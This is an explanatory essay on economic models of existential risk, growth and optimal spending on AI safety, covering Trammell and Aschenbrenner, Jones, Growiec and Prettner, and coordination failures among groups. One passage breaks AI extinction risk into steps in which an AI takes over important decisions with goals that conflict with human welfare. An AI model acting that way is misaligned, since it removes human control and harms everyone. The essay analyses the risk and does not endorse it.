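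A temporary boom has the opposite effect. If population grows 2 percent a year for 40 years and then not at all for the next 40, it ends up the same size as it would have been without the boom. The world is more dangerous in the meantime without becoming permanently richer, so the probability of survival falls by 0.17 percentage points.

Faster growth helps because the economy reaches a higher income sooner and responds by moving a larger share of labour to safety research. If that share stayed fixed, faster growth would only raise the hazard sooner.

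### No sacrifice at first, then a growing one

Trammell and Aschenbrenner get a much earlier peak. With their state-risk formula, $\delta=\bar\delta A^a x^b$, the planner does nothing about safety until $b\,\delta V$ reaches 1. Before then, people consume everything they can, and the hazard rises with technology.

The numbers below come from the December 2024 version of their paper, which sets $a$ at 1, $b$ at 2, $\gamma$ at 1.5, and both $\rho$ and the growth of technology at 2 percent. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard is about 0.1 percent in 2024 and rises 2 percent a year until about 2049, when it reaches roughly 0.18 percent and the sacrifices begin.

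After that date the planner keeps $b\,\delta V$ equal to 1, so the hazard falls as fast as $V$ rises. In the long run $V$ rises at $\gamma-1$ times the growth rate of consumption. Write $g$ for the growth rate of technology and $g_x$ for that of the share consumed. The hazard grows at $ag+bg_x$ and consumption at $g+g_x$, so

$$ag+bg_x=-(\gamma-1)(g+g_x).$$

Solving for $g_x$ gives all three growth rates:

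$$g_x=-\frac{a+\gamma-1}{b+\gamma-1}\,g=-\frac{1.5}{2.5}\times2\%=-1.2\%,$$

$$g_C=\frac{b-a}{b+\gamma-1}\,g=\frac{1}{2.5}\times2\%=0.8\%,$$

$$g_\delta=-\frac{(b-a)(\gamma-1)}{b+\gamma-1}\,g=-\frac{0.5}{2.5}\times2\%=-0.4\%.$$

At these rates, safety takes half of potential output after 58 years of sacrifices. Potential output has more than tripled by then, so people still consume about 59 percent more than when the sacrifices began. The hazard takes 173 years to halve, though it falls somewhat faster in the first decades after 2049 because the value of the future, measured in utility, is still rising.

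The probability of survival from 2024 onwards is about 65 percent, compared with 19.3 percent in the 2019 draft. Both simulations use a current hazard of about 0.1 percent and a $\gamma$ of 1.5. They differ mainly in when the hazard peaks, which is after about 25 years in one and after several centuries in the other. The evidence for either date is very weak.

Long-run survival again requires $\gamma$ above 1. If $\gamma$ is exactly 1, $V$ rises by the same amount each year instead of by the same percentage, and the hazard eventually falls roughly as $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of years. The hazard is then about 1 percent after 100 years and 0.1 percent after 1,000. Cumulative risk rises by about 2.3 between years 100 and 1,000, and by the same amount between years 1,000 and 10,000. Catastrophe is certain because this total grows without limit.

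Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare getting richer with becoming more patient, since both make the planner more willing to sacrifice consumption for safety. In their simulation, patience has the larger effect on the hazard. Once the planner is already sacrificing a lot, halving the discount rate lowers the hazard by 43 percent, while doubling the level of technology lowers it by only 13 percent, because better technology also adds danger.

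### How fast growth should be

Faster growth raises the chance of survival in this model for two reasons. Society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology, and the prospect of a richer future makes people more careful before it arrives. If technology jumped ten years ahead today, the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. Nearly all of this gain comes from skipping ten years of danger, because the planner isn't doing any safety work yet.

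Growth can also be too slow for survival. Suppose technology keeps improving but its growth rate fades, so that its level rises as $t^k$. With Trammell and Aschenbrenner's numbers, survival is possible only if $k$ is above 5. In the two-sector models, a fixed number of scientists gives a $k$ of only 1 when $\alpha$ is 1 and $\phi$ is 0. Unless the population grows or AI systems add to the number of effective researchers, growth in that case would be too slow to prevent an eventual catastrophe.

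These results assume pure state risk. The December 2025 version also covers transition risk, and the growth rate that minimises risk is still typically positive. Faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk up to that rate, but beyond it, faster growth raises both consumption and risk.

A positive rate can still be lower than the current one. Suppose society has to pass through a certain range of technologies, with a state risk of 0.1 percent a year, and that doing so in 20 years adds 0.04 of transition risk. Suppose halving the time doubles this transition risk.

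| Years taken | State risk | Transition risk | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| 28 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.057 |
| 40 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.008 | 0.108 |

A society on course to take 10 years should slow down a lot, and one on course to take 100 years should speed up. Stopping is the worst choice because state risk then accumulates forever.

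*Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, goes further and concludes from the new version that caution belongs "in steering and reinforcement, not in braking". But it also reproduces a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In that case, slowing down can be safer for a society that is already moving quickly.

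### How fragile the results are

Critics often say that small changes in these models' assumptions overturn the conclusions, and they are largely right. In the 2019 draft, with $\theta$ at 1, lowering $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.19 makes catastrophe certain. In the later model, lowering $\gamma$ from 1.5 to 0.75 makes the hazard settle at 0.25 percent a year, so civilisation can expect to last about 400 years. If growth stopped today, with the hazard at 0.1 percent a year, civilisation could expect to last 1,000 years.

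The effect of faster growth on risk also depends on what makes the world safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is technology multiplied by a factor that falls as $1/(1+t)^2$, because safety improves over time however fast technology grows. If technology grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 percent. If it grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the hazard falls too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite, and the chance of survival is zero.

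*Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3* suggests several changes that could matter in the same way. AI and synthetic biology could each have their own $\epsilon$ and $\beta$, and some consumption goods could be riskier than others. $\beta$ could also rise over time if people became wiser for reasons unrelated to growth. With $\epsilon$ at 0.4, a rise in $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.5 would make the scale effect negative, so growth would start to make the world safer even with a fixed safety share. Waiting for that rise might then be better than hurrying.

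The case against permanent stagnation is much harder to overturn, because it requires only that the hazard stays above some positive level once growth stops. It doesn't depend on $\gamma$, the discount rate or what the planner does. However, it doesn't apply to a pause of a few years. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a five-year pause adds 0.005 to cumulative risk, and it could easily reduce later risk by more than that if people used the time to make the next technology safer.

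The tendency to spend more on safety as people get richer is also fairly robust. It appears whether the danger comes from consumption or from technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner extend their main results to a wider class of hazard formulas in an appendix. As long as $\gamma$ is above 1 and safety work remains effective, the planner will accept less and less danger. That supports a rising safety share, but it doesn't establish when the rise should start or justify the 19.3 or 65 percent survival figures.

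### Centuries and AI

The long horizons are a serious weakness when the danger comes from AI. In Aschenbrenner's simulation, a century at today's hazard accounts for only 6 percent of all future danger. Many people who worry about AI expect most of the danger within a few decades, and faster growth raises the hazard over that period in the simulation. The later benefit of faster growth depends on a peak in the hazard that is centuries away.

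Speeding up growth in the later model doesn't fix this. If technology grew 10 percent a year instead of 2, the period before any sacrifice would shrink from 25 years to about 5, and the share of output consumed would eventually halve every 12 years. The probability of survival would rise from 65 percent to about 92 percent or slightly more, because the model contains only state risk, and growing five times as fast means spending a fifth as long at each dangerous level of technology. People who fear a rapid AI transition think the speed itself is dangerous, and this version of the model rules that out by assumption.

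A contributor to the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* argues that the case for hurrying probably fails if the peak in risk is high enough, as it might be for AI. They would rather flatten the peak by spending a larger fraction of resources on safety while growth stays the same. Under pure state risk, getting past a high peak faster still helps, but flattening it can help much more. For example, a hazard of 5 percent a year for 20 years gives a 37 percent chance of survival. Shortening the period to 18 years raises that to 41 percent, while halving the hazard over the full 20 years raises it to 61 percent.

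The order in which technologies arrive also matters more when the dangerous period is short. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that if transformative AI could come soon, developing protective technologies several years before dangerous ones could be quite valuable. A head start of a few years makes little difference in a simulation that runs for a thousand years, but it could cover much of the dangerous period if most of the danger falls within a single decade.

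All of these models also let people change jobs instantly. This assumption does little harm when the best safety share rises over centuries, since new generations can train for the work, but it is unrealistic when the share has to rise within a few years, because car workers can't become experienced AI safety researchers that quickly. A planner who expected such a rise would have to start training people while the hazard was still low, before the rule for workers assigned them to safety research.

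## Sizing the safety effort for AI risk

If most of the danger from AI falls within a few decades, safety spending has to last ten or twenty years rather than a thousand. In his paper on AI spending, Jones asks what share of GDP people should spend over such a period to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone.

### Covid and the price of a 1 percent risk

Jones starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit the deaths. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount. In an earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he assumed a mortality rate of 0.44 percent and found that society would have given up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

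Jones admits that the comparison is loose. Most of the cost in 2020 came from people staying at home, and the nearest equivalent for AI is holding back a dangerous system rather than hiring researchers.

His second argument uses the value of a statistical life, which American agencies put at about \$10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth \$100,000 per person, which is more than yearly GDP per person of about \$85,000. The \$100,000 is a single sum for removing the whole risk. Spread over twenty years, it comes to about 6 percent of GDP a year, or about 12 percent if spread over ten. If safety work can remove only part of the risk, people should pay less.

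### Jones's model and its baseline

In the model, one person stands for the whole population. For ten years this person divides income between consumption and safety. At the end of the ten years the catastrophe either happens or never will. Jones uses the one-off formula for risk, with $s$ now standing for the share of GDP that goes to safety in each of the ten years. His baseline values are:

- a 1 percent chance of extinction with no safety spending ($p_0$);
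- half of that risk removable ($r=0.5$);
- half of the removable part gone if people spend one whole year's GDP on safety;
- a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, which is \$10 million divided by \$56,000;
- $\gamma$ at 2, a discount rate of 1 percent a year, and no weight on future generations.

The second and third values are the middle of the possible range because nobody has measured either. Spending 10 percent of GDP for ten years adds up to one year's GDP, so each 10 percent halves the removable risk that remains. This makes $\kappa$, the speed at which spending removes risk, about 6.9. The earlier illustration of the formula, in which each 1 percent halved the remaining removable risk, was ten times as optimistic.

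A 40-year-old who might live another 40 years will have only 30 left when the danger arrives. After this adjustment and discounting, a life is worth about 122 years of consumption. Jones then sets the cost of a little more spending equal to its benefit:

$$e^{\kappa s}=\kappa\,r\,p_0\times122\times(1-s)^2.$$

The last factor accounts for consumption becoming more valuable as people give more of it up. With the baseline values, $\kappa\,r\,p_0\times122$ is about 4.2, and the solution is $s=15.8$ percent. Spending that much would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

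| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP, per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Life worth \$5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
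| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Modest concern for future generations | 29.5% | 0.56% |

In the last row, concern for future generations makes survival worth about 3.7 times as much. Jones describes this as a tripling, but he allows for ten years of ageing only when he values people who are already alive.

The best amount to spend is zero if even the first dollar costs more than it is worth, which happens in this equation when $\kappa\,r\,p_0\times122$ is below 1. Jones gets this result by cutting either the removable fraction or the effectiveness of spending to a fifth of its baseline value, or by lowering the initial risk to 0.1 percent.

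Jones also solves the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranges from 0 to 2 percent, the fraction of it that can be removed from 0 to 1, the value of life from \$5 million to \$15 million, and the time until the danger arrives from 5 to 20 years. The best level of safety spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is zero in 33 percent of the runs and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent. The average rises to 18.4 percent with modest concern for future generations, and to 20.7 percent with an initial risk of up to 10 percent. In the Australian Treasury's public lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the speaker gives "above 8 per cent" as Jones's baseline, but that figure is the average of the simulations.

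### Ten years of spending at the price of one

The baseline result fails a simple check. By Jones's own reckoning, removing all of the removable risk is worth about 60 percent of one year's GDP (half of 1 percent of 122 years' GDP). Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP, more than twice what complete success is worth, and would remove only two thirds of the removable risk.

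Jones's March 2025 draft has a unit error. It uses 180 for the value of a remaining life, which is the number of years of consumption, but a period in the model lasts ten years, so the figure should be 18. The equation therefore includes ten years of spending in the benefit but only one year in the cost.

Correcting this means dividing the right-hand side by ten. The 4.2 becomes 0.42, and optimal spending in the baseline is zero. It is also zero in every variant in the table except the one with concern for future generations, where it is 4.9 percent. Most of the simulation runs would give zero too. The calculation of \$100,000 per person is unaffected, because it correctly spreads a single sum over the years.

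The correction matters less if the risk is higher. Dividing by ten has the same effect as cutting the initial risk to a tenth, so the right answer for a 10 percent risk is the one Jones gives for a 1 percent risk.

| Chance of extinction after ten years, with no safety spending | Best share of GDP, no weight on future generations | Best share with modest weight on them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
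| 1% | 0% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 8.3% | 22.3% |
| 10% | 15.8% | 29.5% |
| 20% | 23.2% | 36.5% |

If people give no weight to future generations, safety spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent. Jones's conclusion that people should spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year therefore holds only if the risk is well above his baseline, people give some weight to future generations, or safety work achieves more per dollar than he assumes.

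### Whose probability to use

The answer in the table depends on a probability, and experts' estimates of it differ by a factor of thousands. *The Economics of p(doom)* collects estimates ranging from below 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun) to above 95 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky), including 0.38 percent from a group of "superforecasters" (people with good records at prediction) and 50 percent from Geoffrey Hinton. The largest survey covered 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, the median answer was 5 or 10 percent depending on how the question was worded, and between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave more than 10 percent.

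Most of these numbers are not estimates for the next ten years. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, uses Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI over a century. Ord multiplies a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by a 20 percent chance that such AI leads to an existential catastrophe. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, it is about 1 percent a decade, and the best level of spending in the corrected model is zero. If the whole 10 percent falls within the coming decade, the best level is 15.8 percent of GDP. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about the budget because they expect it to arrive at different times.

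The optimal spending also depends on how a planner combines different opinions. Suppose two equally credible experts put the risk over the decade at 0.1 percent and 10 percent. The ordinary average of their estimates is about 5 percent, which justifies spending 8.4 percent of GDP. The geometric mean, which forecasters sometimes prefer for small probabilities, is 1 percent and justifies no spending. A planner who maximises expected welfare should use the ordinary average, because the expected harm from a catastrophe is proportional to its probability. High estimates therefore have a lot of influence even when few people hold them, so the planner has to decide how much to trust those people.

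Experts can also agree on the total and disagree about how much of it research can remove. *The Economics of p(doom)* breaks the risk into four steps: transformative AI arrives ($p_1$), it takes over the important decisions ($p_2$), its goals conflict with human welfare from the start ($p_3$), or they fit at first but it can't correct them later ($p_4$). The total is

$$p_1p_2p_3+p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4.$$

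If every step has a probability of 50 percent, the total probability is 19 percent. Research on AI goals mainly lowers the probabilities of the last two steps, and halving both would reduce the total to 11 percent. Laws that stopped AI systems from taking over decisions would lower $p_2$ instead, and halving it alone would reduce the total to 9 percent. The removable fraction $r$ therefore depends on which measures the budget funds.

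### Whether to run the AI at all

In the models so far, AI arrives whatever anyone decides. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones lets the planner choose whether to use the AI, but not make it safer. Running it raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance per year of killing everyone. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the risk from one more year of running the AI is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption. This is less than the 10 percent gain, so the planner runs it.

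As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain. How soon that happens depends on $\gamma$. The table also shows the largest one-time risk the planner would accept in a second version of the model, where AI permanently raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. Jones doesn't report results for $\gamma = 1.5$, so that row is calculated from his formulas.

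| $\gamma$ | Years the AI runs | Total risk from running it | Largest one-time risk accepted | The same, if AI also halves the ordinary death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 8% | 10% | 34% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 5% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 2% | 27% |

With $\gamma$ at 1, the planner accepts a one in three chance of extinction to make people 55 times richer if they survive, but with $\gamma$ at 2, the planner stops once people are 57 percent richer. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk so much because, unlike extra consumption, extra years don't lose value as people get richer.

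If the danger is 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent, the planner never switches the AI on in any of the cases in the first three columns, because 2 percent times six is 12 percent, which exceeds the 10 percent gain. The limit is about 1.7 percent a year. Research that lowered the danger from 2 percent to 1 percent would save lives if the AI were coming anyway. It would also make the AI worth using when it previously wasn't, a benefit that a budget for an unavoidable risk leaves out.

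### What people would pay to be certain

The April 2026 revision of *The Economics of p(doom)* gives a much more cautious answer. In its main case, $\gamma$ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent, and AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts a one-time extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent, and accepts certain extinction only if it is at least 196 years away.

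The 0.28 percent limit on acceptable risk is low mostly because of how the paper measures consumption. The paper sets the utility of being alive to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and its results match a value for today's consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum. That looks like yearly consumption in dollars, with the minimum at one dollar a year. At $\gamma=1.5$, this ratio makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas evidence from wages suggests 4 to 6. If a year of life were worth 6 years of consumption and everything else stayed the same, the planner would accept a risk of about 16 percent. The 0.28 percent limit therefore shouldn't carry much weight, but the paper's broader point that the answer depends heavily on $\gamma$ still holds.

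Their estimates of willingness to pay use $\gamma=1$, where this problem is much smaller. Willingness to pay here is the fraction of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to remove the risk completely. It is 87.5 percent for a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, and about 25 percent for a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction followed by a 1 percent chance of extinction 50 years later.

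In an economy growing 30 percent a year, even sacrifices this large only delay gains in consumption. Someone who gives up 87.5 percent of consumption reaches each level of consumption about seven years later than otherwise, and someone who gives up 25 percent reaches it about one year later. Waiting a year to avoid two 1 percent risks of extinction doesn't seem strange.

Growiec and Prettner compare these percentages with actual safety spending and call the underinvestment "colossal". The comparison leaves out how much the spending would reduce the risk. People might pay 87.5 percent of consumption for certain safety, but it isn't available. If a trillion dollars of research would lower the risk only slightly, a large willingness to pay for complete safety doesn't make that research worthwhile.

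*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that acknowledging a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient. A family with children continues after one member dies, so if births exactly replace deaths, a planner who cares about the family as a whole doesn't discount the future for individual deaths. But extinction ends every family at once, so a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent adds about one percentage point to the discount rate, whether people are selfish or care about their descendants.

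Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it. Their conclusion, like Thorstad's similar argument about pessimism, holds for projects that lower the risk by a fixed amount but not for safety work that removes a fixed fraction of it. They note a similar exception, that the paradox goes away if people believe a particular project will lower the risk. In Jones's model, a higher initial risk from AI always raises the optimal amount of safety spending or leaves it at zero.

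### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley avoid most of these questions by evaluating their \$400 billion package of projects to reduce risks from nuclear war, pandemics and AI the way a US agency would evaluate a road safety rule. They count any catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, even if humanity survives.

They expect the package to lower the probability of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion out of 9 billion people, this lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At \$7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is \$1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years reduces it to \$646 billion, which is still well above the cost. About 80 percent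 of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

Almost every assumption in this calculation lowers the estimated benefit. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely. With that figure, a life worth \$11.8 million and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost. The weak part of the calculation is the assumed reduction, which rests on a judgement, although a modest one. They defend it by asking the reader to imagine thousands of worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand.

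Nearly all of the itemised costs, which total about \$320 billion, are also for pandemics, and AI safety and governance account for at most \$10 billion. To pay for itself under the same cautious assumptions, that \$10 billion would have to lower the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000, which is a small reduction if AI poses a risk of even 1 percent. This is a stronger argument for some extra spending than Jones's model provides, but it doesn't justify spending whole percentage points of GDP.

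### From budgets to people

The United States has about 160 million workers, so 1 percent of them is about 1.6 million people. A budget of 1 percent of GDP is roughly \$280 billion a year. If a safety researcher costs four times what an average worker produces, or \$700,000 a year, as in the earlier example, that budget pays for only about 400,000 people.

Few people actually work on AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts about 500 full-time workers at 49 organisations in policy, governance and advocacy, a number growing by about 30 percent a year. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources*, which includes technical researchers, gives a worldwide total of about 1,100, up from about 400 in 2022. These totals depend on whose work is counted as safety work. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* who works at one of the listed organisations said that perhaps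 only a quarter of its 25 staff do work relevant to governing transformative AI. Such counts can also easily miss engineers who spend part of their time making AI products safer.

Spending is even harder to estimate. Longterm Wiki puts it at \$150 million to \$400 million a year, but the wiki relies partly on machine-written summaries, so this range is rough at best. A budget of 1 percent of American GDP would be at least 700 times as large. Some recent pledges are much larger than current spending. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation has pledged \$25 billion to causes that include technical solutions for resilience to AI, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from it. The pledge also covers other causes, and it is not yet spending. For comparison, private investment in generative AI was \$33.9 billion in 2024, and OpenAI's Stargate data-centre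 project involves pledges of \$500 billion over four years.

One percent of the American workforce is thus more than a thousand times as many people as work in AI safety worldwide. Whether and how far the field should grow depends on what each addition would achieve. The next table shows how much of the risk a larger field would have to remove over ten years for the benefit to Americans alone to justify its cost. The figures assume that each person costs \$700,000 a year, that each American life is worth \$10 million, and that there is no discounting.

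| People added | Cost over ten years | Needed if the risk is 0.1% | Needed if it is 1% | Needed if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | \$7.7 billion | 0.2% of the risk | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| 10,000 | \$70 billion | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 100,000 | \$700 billion | 21% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1.6 million | \$11.2 trillion | impossible | 34% | 3% |

Doubling the field is easy to justify in every column. If the risk is 1 percent, the additional 1,100 people need to remove only one part in 4,300 of it. Adding 1.6 million people is much harder to justify, because they would have to remove a third of a 1 percent risk. The expert probabilities therefore hardly affect whether to double the field, but they largely determine whether to add 1.6 million people.

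### Why not hire a million people now

Jones's formula is a poor guide to a field this small. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, the first dollar has only a limited effect, so the optimal spending can come out as zero even when a few cheap projects would pay for themselves many times over. The formula also doesn't show when those projects would run out. Real returns probably fall as the field grows, because later recruits take on less promising ideas or repeat what others have done, so hiring the first 10,000 people could easily be worth the cost even if hiring another million weren't.

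Skilled people are also scarce. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) identifies them as the bottleneck for AI safety work, and notes that MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, has supported only several hundred scholars since 2021. The study looks for more in IT consulting firms, some of which employ hundreds of thousands of workers. Consultants could probably take over much of the engineering and testing, but it is less clear that many could choose good research questions, which usually takes years of experience.

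At 30 percent growth a year, a field of 1,100 people would take about 28 years to reach 1.6 million. Even if it doubled every year, with each member training one newcomer, it would take more than ten years. A planner who expects the danger within a decade can't hire enough people in time. Trying to would leave inexperienced people supervising even less experienced ones, and would take experienced researchers away from their own work when it is most valuable.

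Some of the budget should therefore go to things other than salaries, such as more computing power, which lets the existing researchers run larger experiments. The budget can also cover the cost of delaying a new AI system's release. If the system would raise GDP by 3 percent, holding it back for four months of testing costs 1 percent of a year's GDP. That is as much as 400,000 safety researchers would cost for a year, though the testing might need only a few hundred people.

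## What people and firms choose without coordination

The budgets so far are what a single planner would choose when funding safety work and counting the benefit to everyone it protects. Countries and firms usually count only part of that benefit, so they choose less safety work than the planner would. The size of the shortfall depends mainly on how much of the world each country or firm cares about.

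### Ten groups instead of one planner

Suppose the world consists of $N$ identical groups, such as blocs of countries ($N$ here counts groups, not people). Each group divides its own workers between production and safety research, cares only about its own members' survival, and takes the other groups' choices as given. Neither Jones nor Aschenbrenner solves this case, but solving it requires only one change to the derivation of the planner's rule.

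When one group moves a small fraction $\Delta$ of its workers into safety, each of its members loses $u'(c)\,c\,\Delta/l$, as before. But the group has only $1/N$ of the world's workers, so the world's safety goods rise, and its consumption falls, by only $1/N$ as much in percentage terms. Each member therefore gains

$$\frac{v\,\delta}{N}\left(\frac{\beta}{1-l}+\frac{\epsilon}{l}\right)\Delta.$$

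Setting the gain equal to the loss and rearranging gives

$$\frac{1-l}{l}=\frac{\beta\,\delta V/N}{1-\epsilon\,\delta V/N}.$$

With $N=1$, this is the planner's rule. With more groups, each one acts as if the expected loss from a year's danger, $\delta V$, were $1/N$ of its actual value.

In the earlier example, $\delta V$ is 0.19 and the planner puts 5.8 percent of workers into safety. With ten groups, $\delta V/N$ is 0.019, and the safety share would fall to about 0.6 percent if the hazard stayed at 0.1 percent a year. But having far fewer safety workers raises the hazard, which gives each group more reason to hire them. The safety share settles at about 1 percent and the hazard at about 0.175 percent a year, 1.75 times the planner's.

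| Number of groups | Safety share if the hazard stays at 0.1% | Safety share once the hazard responds | Hazard per year | Chance of surviving a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planner) | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.10% | 90% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 3.4% | 0.12% | 89% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.175% | 84% |
| 100 | 0.06% | 0.16% | 0.30% | 74% |

People in the ten-group world consume about 5 percent more than they would under the planner. They are still worse off, by the equivalent of about four years' consumption each, because the harm from the extra danger outweighs the benefit of the extra consumption.

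The formula shouldn't be applied to 8 billion separate individuals. It would give a hazard of nearly 40 percent a year, but only because the hazard in Aschenbrenner's model becomes infinite when nobody works on safety.

Groups of unequal size put more workers into safety than the same number of equal groups would. If one group has half the world's people and five others have a tenth each, the large group puts about 6.6 percent of its workers into safety and the small ones put in none. The total is 3.3 percent of the world's workers, nearly as many as with two equal groups.

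In this model, an outside donor can't easily close the gap. Extra safety workers lower the hazard, so each group has less reason to pay for its own, and the groups withdraw nearly one worker for each one the donor adds. This stops once the groups have nobody left to withdraw. AI safety may be close to that point already, since so few people work on it.

### Where the gap comes from

In the formula, each group ignores both the protection that its safety workers give to outsiders (the public-good problem) and the danger that its production creates for them. These are separate mistakes, and the next table shows the effect of removing them one at a time, with ten groups and the hazard held fixed.

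| What the groups ignore | Safety share at a hazard of 0.1% | At a hazard of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (planner) | 5.8% | 46% |
| Only the danger their production creates for others | 5.4% | 30% |
| Only the protection their safety work gives others | 0.6% | 8% |
| Both | 0.6% | 4% |

At the level of hazard assumed for today, the public-good problem explains nearly all of the gap between what people choose and what a planner would choose. The danger from production matters much more when the hazard is high, because the planner would then cut consumption specifically to reduce that danger.

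Scientists also face the problem that other people can use their designs without paying. Suppose inventors of consumption designs can sell them worldwide, while inventors of safety designs can collect only from their own group. With ten groups, a safety design earns its inventor a tenth of what it is worth. In the earlier example, the share of scientists in safety would fall from 5.1 percent to about 0.5 percent if the numbers of designs kept growing at the same rates. If inventors could not charge outsiders for either kind of design, the split between consumption and safety research would hardly change, but there would be too little of both.

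Inventors also ignore their effect on other scientists. When $\phi$ is positive, today's designs help later scientists, who don't pay for the help, so there is too little research. When $\lambda$ is below 1, scientists partly duplicate each other's work, which leads to too much research. These effects apply to both sectors, so they mainly distort the total number of scientists rather than how they are split between the sectors.

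Private discounting can widen the gap even if there is only one group. At a hazard of 0.1 percent, a planner who discounts at 1 percent a year because the population is growing wants a safety share of 11 percent. A mortal person who discounts at 3 percent wants 3.9 percent. A politician who counts only the next four years would choose about 0.5 percent, roughly what each of ten patient groups would choose at that hazard. Whether the lower shares are a mistake depends on whose discount rate the planner should use. If the planner adopts the public's rate, impatience creates no gap.

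### When private choices match the planner's

In Jones's model, each person's death rate depends on the safety goods that person has. Someone who buys 1 percent more of them lowers their own death rate by $\beta$ percent, which is worth $\beta\,\delta V$ percent of a year's consumption to them. The purchase costs $(1-l)/l$ percent of a year's consumption. The two are equal when

$$\frac{1-l}{l}=\beta\,\delta V,$$

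which is the planner's rule when consumption is harmless. People who buy airbags for themselves therefore don't need a planner to tell them how many to buy, provided that they understand the risk and that sellers charge similar markups on safety goods and other goods.

Even when people buy safety for themselves, as with airbags, they may buy slightly less than a planner would choose. In Jones's 2010 draft of *Life and Growth*, the planner counts the discoveries that a larger population makes, so saving a life is worth more to society than to the person saved. The buyer has no reason to take that extra value into account.

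The same draft begins with a simpler model in which faster growth raises the death rate. Jones says readers can interpret this rate as either many independent deaths or one disaster that kills everyone. The best growth rate is the same in both cases because a person loses the same future. Market outcomes would differ greatly, since people can buy themselves protection from the first risk but not the second. Jones mentions that there could be externalities (costs or benefits to people outside a transaction), "particularly when 'existential' risks are under consideration", but does not pursue the question.

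Choices also match when one actor bears the whole loss. A company that tests a rocket engine where an explosion can destroy only its own equipment has an incentive to choose the right amount of protection. A binding agreement among the ten groups would have the same effect, but each group would be tempted to break it. A group that moved all its safety workers back into production for a year would consume 6.2 percent more. The extra danger would cost its own members only about 0.7 percent of a year's consumption, and the other nine groups would bear the rest.

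### Whether the planner's path is a forecast

Aschenbrenner warns that his optimal path does not predict what any particular country will do, but he gives two reasons to study it. First, nobody knows which institutions will exist in a few centuries, but they will probably aim for something like the optimal allocation, so the path may roughly describe the outcome. Second, the path is the most that an impatient public would support, even with perfect institutions. He adds that a rising hazard over the past century is not necessarily a market failure, since impatient people might have chosen it.

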